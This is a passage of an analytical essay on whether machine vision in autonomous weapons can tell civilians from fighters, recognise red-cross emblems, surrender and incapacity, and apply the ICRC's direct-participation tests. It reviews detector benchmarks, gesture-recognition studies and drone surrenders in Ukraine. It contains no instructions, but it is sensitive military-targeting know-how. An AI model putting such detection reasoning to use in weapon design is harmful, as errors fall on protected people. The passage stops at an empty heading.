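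The best of them reached an average precision of 29.3 per cent. On the aerial frames alone, the best unmodified detector reached 18.7 per cent, and extra training on VisDrone's civilian street scenes raised the best result to 27.1 per cent. On a stricter measure, which averages the scores over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, no detector exceeded 10 per cent for small objects (no more than 32 by 32 pixels) seen from the air. For people larger than 96 by 96 pixels, every unmodified detector scored at least 58 per cent. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from size and viewpoint, since the same software does reasonably well on people in military scenes who fill enough of the picture.

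These scores are probably lower than a military developer would get. The detectors had no training on military footage, and some lost marks for drawing a box around a tank without its barrel, which matters little for detecting the tank. The comparison between air and ground is rough because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

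Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues trained a small detector on KIIT-MiTA ten times, with different random starting points, and obtained a mean average precision of 73 per cent over the seven classes. Soldiers had the lowest score, at 61 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for tanks. Soldiers are smaller than tanks and can crouch, so a lower score is to be expected. When each detector could train on only one drone's share of the images, the score for soldiers fell to 49 per cent, so larger and more varied collections should improve results. These figures measure how well the detector finds soldiers in pictures of military scenes. They do not show how often it would mistake a civilian for a soldier, because civilians are not one of the seven classes.

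Heat might help in finding people at night. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained and tested a detector on four altered versions of KIIT-MiTA. Mean average precision was 60 per cent on grey images, 68 per cent on "thermal" images, 70 per cent on "night vision" images and 69 per cent on images with light fog and blur. But the researchers made the thermal images by turning the photographs grey and recolouring bright areas as hot and dark areas as cold, so a soldier in dark clothing appears cold. The recoloured images cannot contain any information that the grey ones lack, so the eight-point gain must come from the training process, not from heat. Shuvo and colleagues cite earlier work by Jiang and others in which detectors reached 88.7 per cent on real thermal images from drones, but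 on a different dataset, so the figures are not comparable.

Vision-language models, a newer kind of software, may do better than any of these detectors. They learn from images together with text, so they can describe a scene in words instead of choosing from seven labels. Liezenga and colleagues call the use of these models on this kind of task underexplored. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) uses them for a related purpose, sorting the images that a classifier gets wrong into groups and describing what each group has in common. On non-military images, the method picked out disturbances that the researchers had deliberately added. On military images, it grouped the pictures by their surroundings, and the group descriptions overlapped. A developer could still use it to learn, for instance, that a classifier tends to fail in woodland.

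Neither study tests whether a vision-language model can tell soldiers from civilians. A strong model would probably describe a policeman or a hunter far better than a small detector does, and could take account of the dogs and the dead pheasants. Running it on the weapon itself is harder because drones and missiles carry little computing power, as Hinck and colleagues note. Better hardware will ease that restriction, but the model will still be describing what is in the picture, and some people's appearance does not match their status.

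### When clothes and status do not match

A detector that recognises camouflage clothing perfectly could still fail to distinguish fighters from civilians. On a stretch of trench with 495 uniformed soldiers and 5 civilians, one of whom wears an army surplus jacket, it would mark 496 people and be wrong about one. In a town with 5,000 civilians and 40 guerrillas, where only 10 of the guerrillas and 1% of the civilians wear camouflage, it would mark 60 people, 50 of them civilians, and miss 30 guerrillas. A developer who tested it only at the trench would not know to expect these errors.

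In the second case, the fighters have chosen to look like everybody else. Parsa treats this as the defining feature of insurgency, in which the weaker side compensates by refusing to identify itself. A weapon that targets people in camouflage would give fighters one more reason to stop wearing it, even if they have a duty to distinguish themselves, and a growing share of the people still wearing it would be civilians.

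Requiring a visible weapon as well as camouflage would spare most of the 50 civilians in the town. It would not spare those who carry guns for ordinary reasons, such as guarding animals or shops, and it would miss any fighter whose rifle is under a blanket. A rifle is also weaker evidence in districts where more civilians own one, and a developer cannot learn the local rate of ownership from images of another country.

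Police officers usually wear a uniform and carry a gun, but they are normally civilians. Under Article 43 of AP I, however, a state may incorporate an armed police force into its armed forces, and must then notify the other side. An officer can therefore change from civilian to combatant with no change in uniform, weapon or duties. Given enough photographs, a detector could learn to recognise a particular force's uniform, and a programmer could enter the force's current legal status by hand. This would work quite well while the entry was up to date, but the detector would not have learned the legal status from the images.

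Army medics have the opposite problem, because they are protected but look like soldiers. They wear the army's uniform and may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. The main visible difference is an armband with a red cross or similar emblem, which would be roughly one pixel wide at Gorgon Stare's resolution. Medical vehicles can be equally hard to tell from other military vehicles. Hinck and colleagues print a photograph of two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one for engineers and one for medics, which differ mainly in the small emblems on the medics' vehicle.

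Some existing weapons could not use that difference even if it were much larger. Hinck and colleagues describe the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches for its own targets without confirmation from a human operator. It attacks when an object meets two of three criteria (shape, material and temperature), and painting a red cross on an armoured ambulance changes none of these.

### Can a machine recognise the red cross?

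The red cross, red crescent and red crystal are meant to be seen. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* states that people and objects bearing these emblems must be respected and protected from harm. The shapes are simple and the same everywhere, so for machine learning, recognising a red cross is much more like recognising a road sign than recognising a civilian.

An ordinary detector can find the red crosses on tents and trucks, at least in good conditions. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, ran a standard detector on video of a mobile military hospital. It drew boxes around the tents and trucks and around the red crosses on them. A simple rule can then infer that a cross is on a tent if the cross's box lies inside the tent's. The demonstration did not include error rates, so it does not show how often the detector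 would miss a flag that is dusty or hanging limp. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, report that field experiments by Australia's armed forces showed this kind of detection to be useful.

People do miss these signs. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians, most of them through human error. They also discuss the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen. By their account, the attackers mistook the hospitals for military targets even though the hospitals had reported their positions and displayed a red crescent. Lewis and Ilachinski write that an operator may overlook an emblem while concentrating on a perceived threat or when using an infrared sensor that does not show colour clearly.

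Software can help with the first of these because it does not become fixated on a suspected gunman. If it only warns the operator about emblems, it can take targets off the list but not add any, which Devitt and colleagues call a safety net. It helps less with the second, because a detector that receives only infrared video also lacks colour. Red and white paint at the same temperature can look much alike in thermal video. An army can deal with this by adding a daylight camera, or by making emblems from materials that show up in infrared, which Hinck and colleagues note the existing rules allow.

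An emblem is evidence of protection, but not proof. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that a marked site may have lost its protection, or a party may be using the emblem unlawfully to deter attack. If weapons reliably held their fire whenever they detected a red cross, some commander would be tempted to paint one on an ammunition truck. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* acknowledges this risk but argues that an enemy's crime does not remove the duty to protect civilians. This argument is convincing when a person can review the alert, because a false alarm then usually causes only a delay. It is harder to accept for a weapon that is out of contact with its operator and would have to let the truck go. Even so, missing an occasional lawful target seems acceptable to avoid bombing hospitals, and armies can prosecute those who abuse the emblem.

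The absence of an emblem, however, proves almost nothing, since most civilians never have one. Aid organisations often use their own logos, which a detector trained on the three emblems would not recognise. The World Central Kitchen convoy that Israeli forces struck in Gaza in April 2024 was visibly marked, but recognising the names of many aid groups on vehicle roofs is a different learning problem from recognising a red cross.

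Just Security argues that American testing rules neglect even protective emblems, which are easier to recognise than civilians. The Department of Defense has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers, and the emblems appear to be missing from training data or treated as background. The article proposes a pass/fail test that an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike where a protective emblem is present. This is a good proposal, largely because everybody can check the right answer. A similar test for "civilian" would first require settling which people in the test images were civilians.

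Hinck and colleagues propose identifying hospitals and other fixed sites by electronic signals instead of paint. Each site constantly transmits a radar signal with its position and a secure code. An approaching weapon that receives the signal looks up the position and code in a database, then sends its own signal to an electronic tag at the site. If the tag responds, the weapon breaks off the attack. The scheme doesn't rely on cameras to recognise the site, but weapon makers would have to fit the receivers and armies would have to trust the database. The ICRC is developing a comparable digital emblem to mark the computer systems of hospitals and aid organisations.

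The radar scheme does not work for a medic on foot, who cannot carry such a transmitter and has no fixed position to look up. For people, Hinck and colleagues suggest marking the fighters instead. Manufacturers would put an electronic tag in every portable weapon, and an autonomous weapon would treat anyone without a tag as protected. They acknowledge that this requires all nations to cooperate and every existing portable weapon to be refitted. The scheme would also depend on fighters keeping a tag that exposes them to attack, and guerrillas who already refuse to wear a uniform would have every reason to remove it.

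## Can a machine recognise surrender and incapacity?

A soldier who surrenders is usually still in uniform, and a wounded one may still have his rifle beside him. A detector that relies on these cues to find soldiers can therefore also pick out those whom Article 41 of AP I protects. To spare them, a weapon has to recognise their behaviour or physical condition before it strikes. The article's three grounds for being hors de combat are enemy control, surrender and incapacity, and a camera would have to detect something very different for each.

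### Enemy control

An army seldom needs a camera to recognise the prisoners it holds, because the soldiers who captured them can report where they are. It is harder to decide whether a soldier can be in the enemy's power before he is captured. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the ICRC's commentary on AP I treats a defenceless adversary as hors de combat even if he has not laid down his arms. On that view, a soldier caught in an open field by an armed drone might already be protected. The article disagrees, arguing that an unarmed person can still kill and that no amount of superior firepower can force someone to stop fighting.

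The narrower reading fits the treaty better. If defencelessness were enough for protection, the separate clause on incapacity would be largely redundant, and almost any infantryman beneath a high-flying drone would be immune from attack. The narrower reading is also far easier to apply by machine, since capture is an event people can record, whereas defencelessness depends on what a soldier could still do to his attacker, including with weapons hidden from the camera.

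### Surrender as an act

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may learn to tell military targets from civilian ones, but argues that they would still find it hard to recognise surrender. One reason is that finding a soldier in a picture is easier than telling that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and put up his hands. In 2015 Sparrow thought that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving machine. That judgement is now out of date, since *FlyPose* (Farooq, Brenner and Stütz, 2026) describes software that finds a person and estimates the position of his joints in about 20 milliseconds, on a computer aboard a flying drone.

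Sparrow's point about context has lasted better. Signals of surrender differ between countries and between kinds of unit. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes on deck. For aircraft in flight, Sparrow finds no widely agreed signal, whereas *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* cites the ICRC's commentary for the view that a pilot can surrender by waggling his wings. That signal works only if his opponent knows the same convention. Because the two sides may have different conventions in mind, Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender fundamentally means recognising an intention.

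Sparrow finds several intentions in surrender. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, and he intends the enemy to see this. He also intends to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable. Sparrow needs this last intention because surrender is a performative, an act performed by giving the signal, much as a couple marry by saying "I do". If the soldier means it, giving the signal turns him from a lawful target into a protected person.

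A soldier who raises his hands may not intend to surrender. Feigning surrender in order to attack is a standard case of perfidy, the abuse of an enemy's trust in the law's protections. Sparrow argues that a machine unable to detect perfidy would be easy to fool, since soldiers could raise their hands whenever it targeted them and resume fighting once it had moved on. A machine could probably recognise the trick if they opened fire on it straight away. But if the same soldiers raised their hands again, it would have to judge whether they meant it this time, which is much harder than recognising raised hands.

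### Does the law require mind-reading?

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that a machine only has to recognise certain patterns to identify surrender. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the person surrendering must make that intention clear. The ICRC's commentary lists familiar ways to do this, such as laying down arms and raising the hands, hoisting a white flag, or saying so. These gestures usually accompany actions that leave the person less able to do harm. A soldier who keeps shooting while waving a white flag gains no protection from it.

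The reply is right about the legal text, and Sparrow's own analysis partly supports it. The soldier in his example intends his surrender to be unmistakable, which is close to what "clearly expresses" requires, and when he succeeds, nobody has to guess at his thoughts. The reply also greatly weakens the argument from perfidy, because a machine could spare everyone who gives a clear signal and treat them as targets again only if they resume fighting or try to escape. Sparrow notes that an attacker may sometimes fire on people who appear to surrender, when it is reasonable to conclude that they are feigning, but a machine need not do so.

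Some enemies will fake surrender to exploit a weapon that holds its fire. An army can tolerate this more easily with a drone than with a patrol, because soldiers who walk forward to accept a false surrender may die. Still, a commander who has lost several drones this way will want the software to require a more convincing signal, and a stricter setting will miss more real surrenders. Perfidy therefore makes the weapon less useful at first, and creates a legal problem for its owners if they respond by tightening the setting.

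The reply is weaker for signals that a person would understand but that aren't on the machine's list. A man with a broken arm can raise only one hand, and another with no white flag may hold up a sock. Article 41 does not limit surrender to particular gestures, and it covers people whom the attacker *should* recognise as hors de combat, so a short list of patterns cannot cover everyone it protects.

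Sparrow considers replacing gestures with a surrender beacon, an electronic device that sends an internationally agreed signal. He finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, much less so for every infantry soldier, and wildly implausible for insurgents. He also sees a dilemma. If soldiers can still surrender in the old ways, the machine still has to recognise them. If only the beacon counts, a soldier who has lost his beacon, or whose battery is dead, cannot surrender to the machine. This is a problem for replacing visual recognition with beacons, but a beacon used alongside it would help soldiers whom smoke or darkness hides from the camera. It would not prevent perfidy, because a soldier could feign surrender with a beacon as easily as with raised hands.

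### The evidence from existing weapons

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* states that machines can reliably recognise patterns such as raised hands and laid-down arms, and that some platforms already do so. However, its supporting note, which cites two articles from 2015, says only that certain South Korean systems "are claimed" to have this ability. One of the articles, *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), concerns the SGR-A1, a robot with a machine gun that guards the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Velez-Green writes that the robot can issue spoken warnings and recognise when an intruder drops his weapon and raises his hands, but gives no test results or error rates. Human Rights Watch (2012) published a photograph of the robot in a test with a "surrendering enemy soldier".

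Such a demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. The sentry also works in unusually easy conditions, which few drones share. It does not move, it monitors ground that the armies keep civilians out of, and its engineers programmed it to treat anyone there as an enemy. It can also challenge an intruder aloud, so he knows he is being watched and has a reason to make his answer obvious.

It is also unclear whether the robot ever acts on its own recognition of surrender. Velez-Green cites several reports that it can select and fire at targets by itself under human supervision, but its maker, Samsung Techwin, has denied this and said that a person must authorise each shot. Human Rights Watch also says that a human gives the command. If the company is right, an operator watching the video could still notice a surrender that the robot missed. Devitt and colleagues, who favour using AI to protect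 people in war, make a more measured claim than the one about existing platforms. They include recognising basic signs of surrender among problems that range from easy to difficult, "but not impossible".

### What gesture recognition achieves

Research on drones and gestures mostly concerns rescue and remote control. Usually, pose-estimation software first reduces each person to a stick figure by locating joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and a classifier then labels the figure's gesture. The stick figure leaves out much irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a jacket. The method suits surrender quite well because raised hands have a simple shape.

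In 2021, Liu and Szirányi's *Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation based on Deep Learning* reported 99.09 per cent accuracy on test data for ten actions, including squatting, punching, making a phone call and waving both arms for help. None of the ten was a surrender, although waving both arms comes close. Six members of their laboratory, all aged 20 to 30, performed the actions indoors while a drone flew two or three metres away.

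The researchers tested the system on a randomly chosen 10 per cent of the samples. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*, points out that with six people such a split has to put the same people in both training and testing, so a model can score well by learning how those six move. Neighbouring video frames are also almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of training frames in the test set. The 99.09 per cent may be a correct measure of how well the system recognises people it was trained on, but it gives very little evidence of how well it would recognise a frightened stranger.

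Such scores can fall when the test conditions differ from those in training. In *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026) trained a classifier on seven hand signals for steering a small drone. It was right 99.7 per cent of the time on randomly chosen frames from a recording session that it had also trained on. When they held back a whole session, so that the room and lighting could be new, average accuracy was 91.0 per cent. When they sent the images through the drone's own video link, accuracy was 78.3 per cent with the drone on the ground and 85.0 per cent in flight. All the tests used a single operator, who knew the signals by heart and stood less than a metre away in flight, so Salih and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy with other people.

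Watching for longer helped less than one might expect. In flight the operator held each signal for several seconds, which gave the classifier dozens of frames to vote on. If its errors had been independent, a classifier that is right 85 per cent of the time would almost always have won such a vote, but it got only 38 of 42 signals right, or 90.5 per cent. Its errors were concentrated in the signal for "back", which it recognised in only 34 per cent of frames. Software that misclassifies the way a soldier raises his hands may likewise go on misclassifying it however long he keeps them up.

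The errors also changed with the setting. After the ground test, the researchers predicted that the classifier would mistake "right" for "back" in the air. In flight, it recognised "right" almost every time and mistook "back" for "left" and "right". An army could not safely assume that a surrender detector would make the same errors at the front as on a training ground.

The stick figure becomes unreliable at greater distances. Farooq and colleagues designed FlyPose for heights of up to 40 metres. On a standard collection of drone images, the version that runs on the drone scored 65.8 out of 100, and the best larger model, which they could not run on the drone's computer, scored 73.2. The score measures how closely the software places the joints to where annotators marked them, not the share of people whose posture it gets right. Some of the weaknesses they report are important for recognising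 surrender. During development, the detector that picks out each person often left out an extended arm when viewing from above, or included a background object that resembled one. The software also struggled with people whose clothing blended into the background, and its poses were less reliable on thermal images. Raised arms are also hard to see from directly overhead, because they point at the camera and appear to have almost no length.

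Tests with staged gestures are better evidence for surrender recognition than for most battlefield recognition, because a surrendering soldier, like a volunteer in a test, is trying to be understood. Unlike the volunteer, he may not know which gestures the system accepts, where its camera is or whether he is facing a machine at all, and he may be half hidden in a trench. Liu and Szirányi's system leaves the result blank when a gesture is not among its ten, and does not recognise people who are only partly in view. If a weapon used such a system, someone would have to decide in advance whether it should hold fire when the result is blank.

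A better experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask volunteers outdoors to signal to an approaching drone that they surrender, without telling them how, and then test the software only on people and places absent from its training data. They should include people with one injured arm, people lying down and people who have not put down their rifles. Current vision-language models, which can process a whole scene, would probably do far better on this test than a classifier with seven signals. But none of these studies ran such a test, so the error rate for surrender remains unknown.

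### Surrenders to drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Soldiers have already surrendered to uncrewed machines. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier in a trench signalled to a Ukrainian drone overhead that he wanted to surrender. The crew, watching by video, used a drone to drop him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to Ukrainian lines. By then Ukraine was running a hotline called "I Want to Live" and had published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone.

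In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region with aerial drones and ground robots, without sending infantry to their position. After one robot exploded at their shelter and a second approached, the Russians wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender and held it up. Drones then guided them to Ukrainian troops. Here too, people steered the machines and watched through their cameras.

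A human recognised the surrender in both cases, so neither is evidence that software can do it. They do show that a drone's video can contain enough information. The crew near Bakhmut did not need to see the man's face up close or hear his voice, so a sufficiently good program with the same video could in principle have reached the same conclusion. The cardboard sign also supports Sparrow's point about context. A gesture classifier would have had no category for it, but a model that can read text might have interpreted the sign correctly, provided that the writing was legible and the model had been trained on Russian.

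Human control of a weapon does not guarantee that the wounded will be spared. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, an earlier paper from the group that proposed electronic tags for weapons, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) refer to a case in the same war in which a human-controlled drone dropped grenades on an apparently injured soldier. They treat it as a reason to develop new forms of protection for the wounded.

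### Wounded, unconscious or hiding

A wound alone does not make a soldier hors de combat. A man with a bandaged leg who is still firing is a lawful target, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* stresses that even an extreme wound does not protect someone who keeps fighting. Legal protection depends on what the injured person can still do, so a program that recognised every injury would still not be able to establish who is protected from the injuries alone.

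Incapacity is sometimes plain from the air, as when a soldier has lost both arms. More often the camera shows a body lying still, and the person may be dead, unconscious, asleep, hiding or waiting in ambush. An unconscious soldier is protected, but a sleeping soldier or one in ambush is a lawful target. Hinck and colleagues print drone pictures from recent conflicts, some of wounded or dead people and others of soldiers hiding, and warn that a system must tell the two groups apart. It often cannot do so from a single frame. If an unconscious man and a man in ambush lie in the same position with the same rifle beside them, no system can reliably tell them apart from that picture alone.

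More sensors can reduce the error, but they help with some distinctions more than others. A thermal camera may eventually distinguish a cooling corpse from a living man, and a radar that measures breathing could do so sooner. Neither would easily distinguish an unconscious man from one who is hiding, because both are warm and breathing. Longer observation is more promising, since a man in ambush may shift his weight or reach for his weapon. A drone with a loudspeaker could also tell the man to raise a hand. Doing so would show that he is conscious and has probably begun to surrender, but a man who doesn't respond may be unconscious, deafened by an explosion or staying still in the hope that the drone will leave.

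Research on casualty detection aims mainly to help medics. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines drone video with data from sensors on soldiers' bodies. The researchers filmed healthy British cadets acting out six scripts, four of injured people (a hurt arm, a hurt head, a limp, and walking followed by collapse) and two of uninjured people (crawling and running). The system identified the right script 71.4 per cent of the time from video alone, and 85.7 per cent of the time when it also had heart rate, breathing, posture and movement data.

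The test may have used as few as seven clips, because the two figures equal five sevenths and six sevenths, and almost every other accuracy in the paper is also a multiple of one seventh. The improvement would then amount to one clip. Adding the raw sensor readings did not improve the score of ATRACT's own video model. The score rose only after the researchers altered the cadets' vital signs to resemble those of intensive-care patients, choosing the pattern according to the injury each cadet was acting. The video-only figure is the relevant one for targeting, because enemy soldiers will not be wearing the attacker's heart monitors.

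The scripts also match the law poorly. The system recognised limping in every test clip, but a limping soldier with a rifle can defend himself. It counts crawling as a sign that someone is uninjured, yet a soldier whose legs no longer work will crawl if he can. These categories are reasonable for a prototype that alerts medics, but a weapon trained on them would learn to spare limping soldiers who can still fight and to kill soldiers who crawl because they are badly wounded.

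DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run a larger effort, the Triage Challenge, in which teams send drones and ground robots to find and assess casualties played by actors and mannequins. Because the wounds are simulated, the organisers know the correct assessment. But a triage system can assume that a person lying still needs help, and if he is in fact hiding, the medics have made an unnecessary journey. A targeting system that wrongly assumes he is hiding kills a helpless person.

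Hinck and colleagues want weapons to recognise helplessness from a person's visible condition, which they call a "passive protective emblem". A wounded or surrendering soldier's posture would signal protected status as a red cross does, but without any marking. They propose to collect daylight and thermal video from the internet and military archives, have annotators label it, and train a pose-based classifier to give at least a yes-or-no answer. A drone that detected a protected person could block the release of its weapon or prompt its operator to confirm the attack. They have not trained such a classifier, so they report no error rate.

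The idea moves some of the burden of recognition from the victim to the attacker, where Article 41 puts it for people who cannot speak or move. The labels are again the weak point, because annotators who see only a motionless body would often have to guess. Later footage could settle many cases, for instance by showing that the man got up or that medics carried him away. But the pictures that Hinck and colleagues print were taken just before a drone dropped its payload, and video from after the explosion cannot show whether the man could have defended himself. Developers would do better with long recordings of people who were not attacked, ideally matched with medical records.

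They would also have to choose which class to define. Hinck and colleagues begin with recognising the wounded and the surrendering. They then suggest, much as Afina does, that the system should positively recognise only people who may be attacked, in their case those actively fighting. That would protect an unconscious man, but also a soldier who is asleep or waiting in ambush. An army that adopts this approach gives up lawful attacks to reduce attacks on the helpless.

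### After the last image

Even if a system recognises a target's status correctly, that status can change before the weapon arrives. Sparrow gives the example of a torpedo, which may run for up to 40 minutes at extreme range. If the target ship's crew surrender after the launch, he regards their deaths as a tragedy but not a war crime, provided that the ship was a lawful target at launch and had given no sign of surrender.

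Unlike a torpedo, an attack drone often carries a camera all the way to the target. FlyPose processes an image in about a fiftieth of a second, so software of this kind could in principle notice raised hands during the final dive sooner than a distant crew with a delayed video feed. This would help only if the drone could still turn away. If it can, its user has a strong reason to keep the recognition software running until the end, because Article 57 requires them to cancel an attack on a person who has become protected.

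Sparrow describes a weapon as on a "tight leash" if it strikes soon after launch, at targets its user has just observed. The user can check for surrender, so the weapon has little need to recognise it. A weapon on a "long leash" searches for hours or months and may strike people its user has never seen. The risk of striking someone who has surrendered grows with time, but not in proportion, because surrendered soldiers eventually leave the battlefield. Suppose 1 per cent of the soldiers in an area surrender each hour and wait two hours for collection. At any moment, roughly 2 per cent of the soldiers there will have surrendered. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender and strikes 50 soldiers in the area at random will, on average, hit one who has surrendered.

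Sparrow cannot decide whether such a use is always wrong, even when the risk is low. He also leaves open whether a reliable weapon must do as well as ordinary soldiers, as well as careful ones, or almost perfectly. He is more troubled by the ban on ordering that there be no survivors. A person who releases a weapon knowing that it cannot recognise surrender has not given that order, but has left some soldiers with no way to surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which argues against Sparrow, concedes in a note that autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are hors de combat, unless their users deploy them in a way that avoids the problem, such as in a single strike that cannot hit anyone it has already wounded.

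Sparrow rejects the view that surrender requires a unit able to accept it and take control of the people surrendering, which would mean that a lone drone had no surrenders to recognise. Article 41 of the treaty supports his position, because it asks for a clear expression of intent and does not mention acceptance. It also requires a party that captures people in unusual combat conditions and cannot evacuate them to release them, with feasible precautions for their safety, so a captor's inability to hold prisoners does not justify killing them.

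Sparrow warns that soldiers might surrender to a drone knowing that it cannot hold them. If no troops came to collect them, they would be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time, and their enemies might come to regard every surrender to a machine as a trick. The Ukrainian cases suggest a way to prevent this, because the machines there could not take custody of anyone but could lead people to soldiers who did. An army that sends armed drones far beyond the reach of its troops cannot do this, and soldiers who surrender to those drones may have to stand in the open for hours, in view of their own side.

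## Can behaviour show direct participation in hostilities?

A civilian who joins the fighting usually has good reason to hide it, unlike a surrendering soldier, who wants the enemy to understand what he is doing. The treaties withdraw protection from civilians who take a direct part in hostilities but do not define what that means. The ICRC's 2009 guidance, drawn up after five meetings with legal experts, counts an act as direct participation only if it passes three tests: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus. The guidance does not bind states, and the United States has not accepted significant parts of it, but its tests are specific enough to compare with what a sensor records.

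### The three tests

An act meets the threshold of harm if it is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects from attack. The harm need not occur, so a sniper's shot that misses still meets the threshold. Military harm can be slight and involve no violence. The ICRC includes wiretapping the enemy's high command, clearing mines that the enemy has laid, and guarding captured soldiers so that their comrades cannot free them. Without military harm, the act must be likely to cause death, injury or destruction, so cutting off a town's electricity does not qualify unless it also hampers an army. Sensors register violent acts fairly well, since a gunshot makes a flash and a noise, but a wiretap may appear on video as a technician beside a junction box.

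Direct causation requires the act to cause the harm in one causal step, or to be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does so. In a drone strike, for example, the person who marks the target and the radio operator who passes on the order both take a direct part, though neither launches the missile. Whether an act is indispensable does not determine whether it is direct participation. Civilian cooks and factory workers participate only indirectly, even though an army cannot fight without food or ammunition, while one of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the others could have managed without him.

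A sensor can measure how close someone is to the fighting and how soon harm follows, and a classifier would very likely learn to rely on both. The ICRC treats them only as indications of direct participation. A civilian who brings soldiers their dinner during a battle is close to the fighting in both place and time but remains protected. Someone who plants a mine that explodes a month later has still caused the harm directly.

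Belligerent nexus requires that the purpose of the act be to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. The ICRC gives the example of a crowd blocking a road that an army needs. Refugees who block it while fleeing the fighting have no such purpose and remain protected, but civilians who block it to hold up government troops so that insurgents can withdraw may be taking a direct part. Aerial images would show a crowd on a road in both cases.

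This test asks whether the conduct, in its circumstances, can reasonably be perceived as designed to help one side by harming the other. The ICRC distinguishes that purpose from the person's private motives, so a villager whom rebels force to fight can lose protection, and so can a child. It wants the answer to rest on objectively verifiable facts, which in principle makes the test easier for a machine, but those facts are often away from the person being observed. For example, the village behind a group of refugees may be burning, or insurgents may be using the road to escape.

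A program could estimate the three tests separately and mark a civilian as a target only if he seems to pass them all. Suppose it gets each test right 90 per cent of the time and its errors on the three are independent. It will recognise 73 per cent of the civilians who are participating (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and wrongly mark about 8 per cent of those who fail exactly one test (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9). Requiring all three therefore favours protection, as the law is meant to. But if the sensors record nothing about purpose and the program treats everyone's purpose as hostile, it will wrongly mark 81 per cent of the people who fail only the nexus test (0.9 × 0.9).

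### Five acts on video

The ICRC's tests give quite different results for five acts that a drone might film.

| Act | Threshold of harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing at troops | Passes | Passes | Usually passes; fails in defence against unlawful violence |
| Carrying a rifle | Depends on the planned or completed act | Passes on the way to or from a specific attack | Depends on whom the rifle is for |
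| Burying a bomb | Passes | Passes, however long the delay | Usually passes |
| Reporting positions by phone | Passes if the report helps an attack | Passes if it feeds a specific operation | Passes if the aim is to help one side |
| Driving ammunition | Can pass on any journey | Passes to an active firing position; fails from factory to port | Usually passes if the driver knows his cargo |

Firing at troops leaves the fullest sensor record. A camera can catch the muzzle flash, microphones can locate the shot, and the harm follows in one step. Only the test of purpose is likely to be hard to apply, as when a shopkeeper fires at looting soldiers. Such cases are probably rare near an active front, so a machine programmed to assume a hostile purpose would usually be right there. It would be wrong more often in a city where the police and ordinary criminals are also exchanging fire.

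Carrying a rifle does not itself cause harm, so it counts as direct participation only as part of something else, such as walking to an ambush. Video may not show whether an armed civilian guard is participating. On the ICRC's reading, a guard who defends a military fuel depot against enemy attack takes a direct part in hostilities, but a guard who protects the same depot from thieves does not. Footage of the two guards may be identical until somebody attacks the depot or tries to steal the fuel, so their orders would be better evidence than more video.

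The main difficulty with buried bombs is still that a camera cannot see what is in the hole. But a person crouching over explosives may also be removing them rather than planting them. A civilian who clears the enemy's mines so that his own side's troops can advance causes military harm and may be taking a direct part in hostilities. If a farmer clears the same mines to plough his field, his act presumably lacks a belligerent nexus, although he makes the same movements.

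The ICRC describes an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who uses a phone to send targeting information to an attacking air force. She is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. Video would not show what she is sending, but an intercepted call may reveal what she said and to whom. She does not have to travel to commit the act, so her participation lasts roughly as long as the call and any preparation for it. An army that needs twenty minutes to intercept, translate and act on a two-minute call will usually reach her after she has regained her protection. The ICRC also argues that soldiers who firmly control the area should not kill her if they could arrest her without extra risk. Krebsbach notes that this position has drawn considerable criticism.

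Whether driving an ammunition truck meets the causation requirement depends on the truck's destination. A drone could follow the truck to find out, so observation can settle more here than it can for the guards. The truck is a lawful target on either journey, but its civilian driver is not one on the road to the port, and an attacker must count his probable death when judging whether the attack would be disproportionate. A detector that labels the whole vehicle "target" does not separate the driver's status from the truck's. Its label would also wrongly cover a driver who does not know that he is carrying a remote-controlled bomb, and who remains protected even though the operation is hostile.

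### When participation begins and ends

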